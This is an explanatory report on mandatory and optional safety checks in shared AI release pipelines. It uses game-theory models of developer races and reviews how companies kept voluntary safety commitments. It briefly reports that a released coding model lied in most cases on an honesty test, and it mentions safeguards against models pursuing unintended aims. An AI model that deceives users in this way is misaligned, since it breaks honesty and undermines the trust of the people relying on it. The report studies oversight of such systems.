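# Mandatory and Optional Safety Checks in Shared AI Release Pipelines

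## What a shared release pipeline is and when a check is mandatory

A release pipeline is the sequence of steps that a finished AI model passes through before people outside the company that built it can use it. The steps usually include testing the model, adding safeguards, putting it on computers that customers can reach, and deciding to open access. Competing developers often send their models through the same steps or through one common stage, which makes the pipeline shared. The host is whoever runs the shared stage, and may be a website that stores models for download, a cloud company, a testing body or a government agency.

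A safety check is any test, scan, filter or review meant to find or stop danger before or at release. Checks take time and money, so a developer that declines one may reach customers before a rival that accepts it. Proposals to address this often would make the check "mandatory", but people use that word for quite different arrangements, including some that let a developer fail the check and still release the model right away.

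### From finished model to public access

Suppose a company has just finished training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. (Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them.) The company has a very large file of numbers, called the weights, on its own machines, and nobody else can use it yet.

Testing comes next, and the company controls nearly all of it. The company decides which tests to run, how long to spend on them, and what counts as a bad result. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework that a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups first issued in 2023, recommends testing internally for harmful output and foreseeable misuse, and changing the release plan if the results justify it. For frontier models, the later checklist, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for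 Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, adds red teaming, in which people attack the model to find out how it goes wrong. Some of those people should come from outside the company, though the company still picks them. The company may also choose to lend the model to a government laboratory, whose staff then choose the tests.

Control over safeguards is more scattered. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, but the filters that screen users' prompts and the model's answers may belong to the developer, the host, or a customer that has built a product on the model. This is one reason Partnership on AI extended its guidance beyond model developers to hosting services, application developers and "model adapters", who modify a model that somebody else trained.

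A developer can then run the model on its own servers and deal with users directly, or hand it to a host. The host sets the terms for a listing, but developers still have a good deal of say. In Microsoft's catalogue for its cloud customers, for example, outside providers choose which of the available deployment methods their models will use.

The last step is opening access to the model. On a download site, the developer usually does this. On a cloud catalogue, the host does it by adding the listing, and access can be partial. For example, the June 2026 edition of Amazon Web Services' *Overview* lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a restricted research preview in a single American region, alongside other models without that restriction.

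After release, a developer can still patch or withdraw a model that users reach only through a server. But if the developer has published the weights, Partnership on AI warns that it cannot in practice shut down the systems others build from them. A check on an open release therefore has to happen before the weights are published to do much good. Partnership on AI also recommends that developers go through the guidance again when they make a large update, such as enabling a text model to handle video.

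### Four kinds of shared pipeline

A model hub is a site where developers publish models for others to download. Hugging Face's hub has more than 2 million public models. Going by Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, the developer does most of the work and makes most of the decisions. It uploads the weights and writes a model card, a page describing the model and its known limitations. It decides whether users must meet conditions before downloading, an option Hugging Face calls important for models with both useful and dangerous applications. Finally, it makes the model public. The developer can also choose to add any test scores it has. Scores submitted by other users appear with a "community" badge.

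In a cloud model catalogue, customers can run models on the cloud company's machines and pay for what they use. Microsoft lists over 1,900 models in its Foundry catalogue, in two groups. It has evaluated the models it sells directly and reviews them under its own responsible AI standards. The second, much larger group comes from partners and the community, and these providers typically validate their own models. Anthropic's Claude models are in this group. Models in the same catalogue may therefore have gone through very different checks, and customers can't tell which checks a model went through just from knowing that Microsoft lists it.

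Government testing programmes are a third kind. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and took a new name in 2026. Its remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet public. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply a version with the safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators can measure the model's underlying capabilities.

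It has become less clear who hosts this programme. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A month later, in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), two former officials said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. For a developer waiting on a result, it matters whether a technical agency or a political office makes the final decision.

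The fourth kind of host is an industry testing body, which competitors set up for themselves. The most prominent example is still a plan. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that the largest AI companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that it is modelled on FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry oversees its own brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

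### Optional, advisory and blocking checks

We can sort the checks in any of these pipelines by who decides whether a check runs, what happens if the model fails it, and whether the developer can reach users without it. The first two criteria give the basic types.

| Type of check | Who decides whether it runs | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | The developer, which may decline and still release | Whatever the developer chooses |
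| Advisory | The host or the law | The release can go ahead, perhaps with a warning attached |
| Blocking | The host or the law | The release cannot go ahead until the model passes |

Whether a check is mandatory or optional doesn't depend on how many developers take it. After CAISI signed new agreements in May 2026, all five major American frontier developers were giving it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The check was still optional because they were doing so voluntarily.

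A government-run check can still be optional. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that tells agencies to design a framework for testing the most cyber-capable models. Under it, developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises giving both jobs to one person. The framework is voluntary, and under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The check is therefore optional, because the developer decides whether to release the model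 even though the government controls the test. The White House finished the framework in August but had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so at that date outsiders could not look up what a bad result would lead to.

A check is optional by the definitions above if the developer can waive it, because the power to waive a check counts as the power to decide whether it runs. Suppose a developer has an internal rule that no model ships until it passes a certain test. The rule works like a blocking check while the managers follow it, but the same managers can drop the test or change the pass mark when a rival announces a launch. Using outside evaluators does not make the check mandatory if the company can end their work whenever it chooses. As the Associated Press observed, OpenAI and Anthropic have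 both promoted independent evaluation firms, but both can limit those firms' access or do without their evaluations.

A filter that is on by default is harder to classify, but it is optional if the party that offers the model to users can turn it off and proceed. Microsoft applies a content filter to many of the language models in its catalogue, and the customer can turn it off when first deploying the model or at any time later. The customer makes this choice rather than the developer, and the filter acts on single prompts and answers, so a failure stops one exchange and not the release. The default probably does affect how many customers keep the filter, since many people never change settings, but it has the least effect on customers who have a reason to remove it.

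The opposite case is a test that everyone must take and nobody must act on. Hugging Face scans every file for malicious code each time a developer adds or changes something, and the developer has no say in it. If the scan finds a problem, users see a warning. The owner gets advice to remove the file, in the words of Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, and that is all the page describes. So the scan is compulsory and also advisory. A warning can do real work if users heed it, and a developer with a reputation to protect may well delete the file within the hour. (The scan looks for hostile code in the file, incidentally. A clean result leaves open whether the model would help somebody plan an attack.)

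### One pipeline or the whole market

The remaining question is whether the developer can reach users without the check. An outside route is any way to reach users that avoids the checked pipeline, such as another hub, another cloud, or the developer's own website.

Suppose a hub goes beyond a warning and refuses to list any model that fails a test. This is a blocking check with no exceptions inside the hub, but a developer that fails, or doesn't want to wait, can still take its model elsewhere. Large developers already have alternatives. A later edition of AWS's *Overview* lists models from OpenAI and Anthropic among more than 100 on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft's catalogue also includes both companies' models. If one of the two clouds imposed a strict test, either developer could keep selling through the other cloud.

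A rule can therefore bind everyone in one pipeline without binding everyone in the market. A host can make a rule for its own pipeline by changing its terms. A rule for the whole market has to attach to the release itself, whatever route the model takes, and this normally needs a law or an agreement that covers every route. FINRA's rules, for example, reach nearly the whole brokerage trade because American securities law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join. A frontier AI body founded by three companies on their own would have no such law behind it, at least at the start, so a fourth company could stay out.

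How many developers a check covers is separate from whether it can block a release. A law could require every developer in a country to run a test and publish the score, but leave the release decision to the developer. That would be an advisory check across the whole market. The strict hub's check can block a release, but developers can avoid it by releasing elsewhere. Which of the two stops more dangerous releases depends mainly on how many users developers can reach outside the hub and how many developers hold back a model after a bad score. If the outside route reaches few customers, developers may have little reason to use it. A developer whose clients all buy through one cloud, for example, might treat that cloud's check as binding even though it is free to leave.

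The boundary of "the market" also has to be defined. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026. CAISI has assessed the model but had no power to block its release. An American law that blocked releases by American developers would not stop American users from getting foreign models like this one unless it also covered the hosts that distribute them.

### Two developers and one hub

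Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each have a finished model and publish through the same hub. The hub offers a safety check that costs a developer $5m and delays its release by three weeks. The check is optional for now, because the hub lists models with or without it.

The market for these models is worth $100m. If A and B release together, each gets $50m. If one releases first, it gets $70m and the other gets $30m. The delay does not shrink the market, and it matters only because it can change who releases first.

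A developer that skips the check also takes on an expected loss of $10m from events such as lawsuits and cancelled contracts. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $100m is an expected loss of $10m. Skipping the check exposes the public to a further expected loss of $40m, which the developer does not pay.

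## Why a developer gains by skipping an optional check

### Solving the two-developer game

If A and B both take the check, each gets half of the $100m market and pays $5m for the check, which leaves $45m. If both skip it, each gets $50m minus an expected loss of $10m, which leaves $40m. If only A skips it, A releases first and gets $70m minus the expected loss of $10m, which leaves $60m, while B gets $30m minus $5m for the check, which leaves $25m.

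| Earnings in $m | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A 45, B 45 | A 25, B 60 |
| A skips | A 60, B 25 | A 40, B 40 |

A earns $15m more by skipping the check, whatever B does. Skipping raises A's earnings from $45m to $60m if B checks, and from $25m to $40m if B skips. The same is true for B, so both skip and earn $40m each, although each would have earned $45m if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public loses the most, with an expected loss of $80m that could have been zero.

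A's net gain from skipping the check is $15m. Skipping moves $20m of sales to A, because A either gains a lead or avoids falling behind. It also saves the $5m that the check costs, but it adds the $10m expected loss.

A developer in this position can want the check to be mandatory and still skip it while it is optional. A rule that bound both developers would raise each one's earnings by $5m, whereas checking voluntarily costs A $15m. Talking it over with B doesn't help by itself, because A earns more by skipping even if it believes B's promise to check.

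### The premises and the objections to them

The argument depends on the check costing the developer something overall. In the example, spending $5m on the check avoids an expected loss of $10m, because the developer can find a dangerous flaw before launch. A developer with no rival would gladly take it. When there is a rival, the three-week delay makes skipping the check more profitable. Even if the host made the check free, a developer would still gain $10m by skipping it. If the host could run the check alongside other launch preparations, with no delay, both developers would take it.

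The argument also requires that being first pays, which is probably its weakest premise. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of models of this kind, notes that most of them assume a winner-takes-all race, while advanced AI may support several products side by side. The example assumes less than that, since the slower developer keeps $30m, and skipping would still pay with a smaller lead, as long as the first mover gets more than $55m of the $100m. But where customers switch easily between models, a three-week lead might well give the first mover less than that, and both developers would then check without being required to.

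A developer gains by skipping the check only if most of the harm falls on other people. Liability law exists partly to prevent this, by making a company pay for the damage it does. In the example, a developer that expected to lose more than $25m by skipping would run the check regardless of what its rival did. It already expects to lose $10m, so the courts would have to shift more than $15m, or about 38%, of the $40m public harm onto it. That would be hard, because somebody has to connect a particular injury to a particular model, and then to a flaw that the check would have found. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of how buyers learn about quality, points out that consumers struggle to do this even with cars and hospitals. A company also can't pay more than it owns, which matters if the harm is very large.

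The remaining assumption is that skipping a check goes unnoticed or unpunished. Customers who care about safety could punish it by buying elsewhere. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal repeatedly with developers. A developer can pay extra to make its product safe, or save the money and risk a penalty such as a fine or a damages claim. Some users adopt the product blindly, some refuse it, and others pay to monitor it and leave if they find it unsafe.

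A developer whose users never monitor its product earns more from an unsafe one whenever the penalty is smaller than the extra cost of safety. If users always monitor, the developer sells them an unsafe product once and then loses them. But monitoring takes effort, so users who have met only safe products are tempted to stop. Bashir and colleagues found that safe products stayed in wide use only if the penalty exceeded the extra cost of safety and monitoring was easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. Otherwise, the market drifted towards everyone using unsafe products or nobody using the products at all.

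Careful products may also be less pleasant to use. In a model by Lewis-Sandy (2026), in *The Two Genie Game*, a community chooses between an AI system that seeks approval and one that audits its own actions for harm and sometimes refuses requests. Under the conditions that favour the careful system, it takes over once enough people have adopted it, but below a critical level the community drifts back to the other one. Even a takeover doesn't guarantee less harm, because the system's audit may weigh harms differently from the community. (The model is about competing AI systems rather than release checks, so it bears on the customer objection only indirectly.)

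Concern for reputation could discourage developers from skipping a check if journalists found out who had skipped. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a model in which a media outlet correctly labels a developer as safe or unsafe with probability q. If users follow the outlet's advice, a safe developer wins a customer with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. If a customer is worth b, a developer gains from being safe only when (2q − 1)b is more than the extra cost of safety. An outlet that guesses (q = 0.5) gives developers no reason to be safe. At q = 0.75, the extra cost of safety has to be less than half of what a customer is worth. Users must also be willing to pay for good reporting when worthless reporting is free.

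The same paper gives cases of companies backing down, such as Google adjusting a search feature that had advised people to put glue on pizza, and OpenAI dropping contract terms that stopped departing staff from criticising it. In both cases, outsiders could find evidence in a screenshot or a document. A skipped check may leave no evidence unless the host publishes a list of which developers took the check.

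An official auditor with powers to demand records would have a better chance. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who tests whether an operator has removed people's data from an AI model when the law requires it. Removing the data makes the AI model worse, so the operator weighs that loss against the expected fine. More intensive auditing catches more violations but costs more. The paper's auditor wants fine revenue net of those costs, and if every operator complied, there would be no fines to collect. Such an auditor would presumably then cut back on auditing, and skipping would become attractive again.

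### When each developer checks if the other does

The dilemma in this example would disappear if skipping the check carried an expected penalty of more than $15m, or if the lead were worth less than $5m. Either change would make checking the better choice whatever the rival does.

A different change makes each developer's best choice depend on the other's. Suppose a developer that skips alone expects to lose $30m, because customers and courts can compare it with a rival that took the check. If both skip, each still expects to lose only $10m, since skipping then looks like normal practice. A lone skipper now earns $70m minus $30m, or $40m, which is less than the $45m it would earn by checking. But if the rival skips, a developer still earns only $25m by checking, compared with $40m by skipping. So each developer does what it expects the other to do. This happens whenever the expected loss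 from skipping is above $25m for a lone skipper and below $25m for each developer if both skip.

In this version, unlike before, a believable promise to check is useful. If A thinks B will check with probability p, A expects 25 + 20p from checking and 40 from skipping, so A checks only if p is above 0.75.

Repeated releases can have a similar effect in the original game. Suppose A and B expect to compete over many future models, and each will check until the other skips, then never check again. If A skips now, it earns $60m on this model and $40m on each later one, compared with $45m on every model if it keeps checking. Checking is at least as good for A if it values earnings from each release at least three-quarters as much as the same earnings from the release before. Each developer must also be able to see whether the other checked.

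### Racing to the Precipice

Real races often have more than two entrants, and a developer can usually cut back on safety without abandoning it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model with both features. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a number μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

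A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The enmity e is how much the teams mind losing to each other. They don't care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level slightly becomes more likely to win, by an amount proportional to 1/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the enmity e times the safety level. But lowering safety also raises the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, the safety level is 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, it is 0.2, and 80% end in disaster. In the two-team case, halving the enmity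 raises the safety level to 1, which removes the risk.

In this model, a disaster harms the team that caused it as much as anyone else. The teams still cut safety because losing the race also harms them. So harm to outsiders, which is a large part of the example of A and B, makes skipping a check worse for the public but isn't necessary for a race to the bottom.

Oddly, the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when both teams know both. A leader has a reason to cut corners if it can see a rival close behind, but not if it can see a wide gap. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge where enmity is low and capability matters little, but total ignorance is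 always safest. This result doesn't support secrecy about safety checks, because the model covers only knowledge of capabilities and leaves out knowledge of how careful a rival has been.

Adding teams usually increases the risk. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability strongly affects who wins. In that case, weak teams are the ones that take risks, and they rarely win against many competitors.

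### Developers that copy the winners

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team works out its best choice. In evolutionary game theory, players instead copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to study an AI race, partly because there was little data on real ones.

In each round of the race, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and moves the developer forward at speed 1, while UNSAFE costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed, s. Each round brings a small income, b, which the developers share in proportion to their speeds. Whoever first completes W steps wins a large prize, B. A developer that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, the risk of disaster. Others may also discover its unsafe behaviour in any round, and it then earns nothing for that round. Some developers always play SAFE,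 some always play UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then copy their rival's last move.

The main results are for a short race, in which the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two safe developers finish together and split the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. The developers are therefore better off both being safe than both being unsafe when s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/s.

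Whether safety spreads depends on how each strategy does against both kinds of rival. If half the prize counts as one unit, a safe developer gets 1 against another safe developer and almost nothing against an unsafe one, which arrives first. An unsafe developer gets 2s(1 − p) against a safe rival and s(1 − p) against an unsafe one. Safety spreads only if the safe developer's total, about 1, is greater than the unsafe developer's total, 3s(1 − p), which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s). When skipping safety makes a developer one and a half times as fast, that threshold is 0.78, although two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones once p is above 0.33.

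| Region (s = 1.5) | Risk of disaster, p | Better for the developers as a group | What spreads by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |
| Dilemma | 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Innovation | Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A and B are in the dilemma region, which grows with the number of developers. With five developers, its upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger field is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer who wins. Copying a rival's last move doesn't help in a short race, because the other developer already has a lead by the time the careful one reacts, and there is only one big prize. Safe behavior was easier to sustain in the repeated game between A and B because each new model gave them something more to lose.

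In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize. Speed then no longer affects the thresholds, and the chance of being found out becomes important. Han and colleagues find some low-risk cases in which developers are safer than is good for them as a group. A contest to launch a finished model a few weeks early looks more like the short race, though a company that expects steady income from many models may fall in between.

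### Punishing risk or punishing broken pledges

The table suggests that a regulator should act only in the dilemma region. But the regulator may struggle to tell which region a new technology is in, since good evidence about its risks may arrive only after many people are using it.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, added developers that play SAFE and slow down any rival that plays UNSAFE, losing some of their own speed in the process. In the dilemma region, this punishment reduced unsafe behaviour, and could do so even when the punisher lost as much speed as the offender. In the innovation region, punishment that slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little also reduced unsafe behaviour, but it lowered welfare because developers as a group did better there by taking the risk. Rewarding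 safe developers with extra speed avoided this problem but usually reduced unsafe behaviour less in the dilemma region. The researchers favour rewards when the risk is unknown, and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

A later model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, lets developers choose whether they can be punished at all. Before the race, two developers may agree to play SAFE. A developer that agrees and then plays UNSAFE faces a sanction, either from its rival or from an outside institution. A developer that openly refuses faces none. The refuser doesn't get a free lead, though, because in the main version of the model the developers that were willing to commit also play UNSAFE when their rival won't. (A version in which they stay safe regardless gave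 similar safety outcomes.)

In the innovation region, developers that openly refused to commit did best, and they took risks without being punished. In the lower part of the dilemma region, developers did best when they committed, kept their word and punished those that broke theirs. Where the risk was high, developers stayed safe even without a commitment. Han (2022) argues in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that punishing all risk-taking reduces unsafe behaviour both where that is desirable and where it isn't, while punishing only broken pledges largely avoids the undesirable reduction.

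The result depends heavily on the punishment working. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat, some developers committed and then cheated. The model also assumes that the other side notices a breach. So its good results for pledges don't carry over to pledges that have no penalty or that nobody can verify.

The more serious limitation is that these models measure welfare as the average payoff of the developers, and a disaster costs the developer that took the risk. A supplement to the 2019 paper spreads the loss to rival developers, but not to the public. Suppose a developer's expected loss from skipping in the example were $3m instead of $10m. A and B would earn $47m each by skipping and $45m by checking, so by this measure both should skip. The public would still face an expected loss of $80m.

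If each developer's disaster also did outsiders harm worth three times that developer's share of the prize, the value of p above which universal safety is the better outcome would fall from 0.33 to 0.08. Much of the innovation region would become part of the dilemma region. The case against punishing all risk-taking is therefore good for technologies whose failures mainly hurt their makers, but much weaker for a model that might help someone attack a hospital.

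A blocking check delays careful and careless developers alike, which removes the careless one's head start, so it also differs somewhat from the punishment these models describe. Han and colleagues come close to this point when they compare AI with vaccines. A vaccine maker can't collect its prize until the authorities approve the product, whereas an AI developer can usually deploy without approval.

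### Why silence may not give a skipper away

So far, customers or journalists have had to find out which developers skipped the check. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason why this might be unnecessary. If some developers can prove that their models are safe, customers can infer that the developers who stay quiet may not be able to.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can publish its score or say nothing. If all of them are silent, customers assume each has the average score, 3, so the developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. Customers then assume the silent developers average 2, so the one with 3 publishes. That lowers the assumed score to 1.5, and the developer with 2 publishes as well. Only the developer with 1 is left, and customers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process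 unravelling. If it worked for safety checks, careful developers would take an optional check to stand out, and the host would hardly need to make it mandatory.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) lists the main conditions for companies to disclose voluntarily. Customers must be able to verify what a company discloses, disclosure must cost little, and customers must draw the right conclusion from silence. The check that A and B face fails the second condition because it costs $5m, plus $20m in sales if the rival skips. Checking would pay only if customers who value a checked model moved more than $15m of sales from the developer that skipped to the one that checked.

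The argument also assumes that the developer already knows its score, which isn't true of one that skips the check. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that sellers may avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can ask for it later. Even a developer that takes the test can sometimes hide a bad result, because others don't know whether the test gave a clear one. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a test that is occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a bad result keeps quiet, and the buyer can't tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive.

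*Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when buyers value a product's features differently, even a high-quality company may stay silent when disclosure is free. A developer might worry, for instance, that a strong safety score would make some customers expect a model that refuses too many requests. Jin and colleagues also take another reason from earlier work. A company might withhold a good score because publishing it would make silence harder to explain when a later score is bad. That seems a real concern for a developer that releases several models a year.

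In a laboratory experiment with 324 participants in the main sessions, Jin and colleagues tested whether people draw the right conclusion when information is withheld. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing, and the other player then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and guessers earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it. The theory predicts that senders with a 2 should also reveal it, but most kept quiet. Silence was the better choice for them because guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. Over 45 rounds, behaviour reached the predicted outcome only when players swapped roles and learned the true number after every round. General statistics about how often senders revealed each number weren't enough.

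Customers for AI models rarely get feedback like that. Someone who buys an unchecked model may never learn what the check would have found. Evidence from ordinary markets also gives the theory little support. Most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless a law requires it, and most groceries had no nutrition information until it became compulsory. Dranove and Jin reviewed evidence from health care, education and finance, and concluded that unravelling often fails to happen. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) adds that some defendants decline to testify and some politicians withhold their tax returns, even though they know people will be suspicious.

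AI developers publish a lot about their models, often in model cards, but a developer writing its own card can choose what to include. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges this problem and suggests outside audits and verification by the platforms that host the models. These would help customers verify what they read, but they wouldn't make a developer take a check that it expects to do badly on.

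Publishing the results may even discourage developers from taking part. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this trade-off in reviews by outside evaluators whom a developer agrees to host. If the findings stay confidential, developers may be more willing to agree, but the public can't judge the review or press for changes. A compromise is to publish the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review, without the findings. Customers could then see which developers had a review, but not how well they did.

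## Voluntary commitments and how companies kept them

In the previous section's models, a promise to take a safety check was useful only if rivals could see whether the developer kept it and the developer stood to lose something by breaking it. Most promises AI companies have made meet neither condition. They form an honour system in which each developer judges for itself whether it has kept its promises.

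Voluntary commitments can fail without anybody lying. A company can skip the check it promised, allow too little time for the check to find much, or rewrite the promise before the check is due. It can also word the promise so that it lapses when a competitor is less careful. There are documented cases of each, though in some the company denies that it broke its promise.

### The 2023 White House commitments

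In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to carry out internal and external red teaming, to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything already on the market, so a company behind the leaders could release a new model without being bound by these promises. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best existing one.

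The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a point only if it had published evidence that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every item separately. They agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team discussed the rest.

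The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The weakest area was protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A thief who copies the weights can pass the model on without any release checks. Companies also scored low, averaging 34%, on rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-made sound and images, but companies that made no such products got those points automatically.

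Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published evidence of red teaming that covered every risk named in the commitment. They were also the only companies to get credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's earlier name) test their models. All 16 companies got credit for reporting what their models could do, which also advertises the models.

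A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024, and just one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything. A company with excellent security might have good reasons not to describe it. The scoring could also be generous, since a company got credit for a helpful step even if it did something else that worked against the commitment. The scores also don't show how much the commitments changed what companies did, because companies may have planned some of this work anyway. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders couldn't check the promises than that companies kept about half of them.

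The companies judged their own compliance more favourably than Wang and colleagues did, and nobody was responsible for settling the disagreements. Meta considered that it had fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because they counted only sharing that went beyond public material. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people for finding security flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

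### Deciding that a promise does not apply

Many companies have since made more specific promises in safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer states which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would keep and follow such frameworks. xAI published a draft made up mostly of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline.

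Under that version, xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model can act on its own, as coding models often do. The article is based on tracking by a campaign group, the Midas Project.

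Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first replied that its tests of the earlier model applied, and later said that it had run additional tests and found the launch safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update, in which case people used the model for seven days before its safety report appeared. Outsiders could not find out whether Google had skipped a check or had only been late in publishing one.

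OpenAI had a similar dispute in the same month over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. As written, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at this rating against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that it had no robust way to measure this ability. Outside analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

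Some of these readings may be right. For example, a limit on lying in conversation might make little sense for a tool that only edits code. But a company that is ready to release a product has a strong reason to prefer whichever reading allows the launch, and in each of these cases, nobody else could decide which reading was correct before release.

### Cutting the check short

A company can also technically keep its promise while giving evaluators very little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule, then got four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation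 often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

The number of days evaluators have with a model can overstate how much testing they can do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes evaluators sharing a single connection to a model and quickly reaching its usage limit. Tests of advanced abilities also need more and more computing power. Evaluators can't easily complain, because they depend on the company for access to its next model. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies.

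If developer A from the earlier example replaced its three-week check with a four-day one, it would keep most of the head start it would get from skipping the check. It could still truthfully tell customers that outsiders had tested the model. Shortening a check may therefore be more attractive than skipping it, and is harder to notice. People know how little time SecureBio had with Astra because SecureBio published the details.

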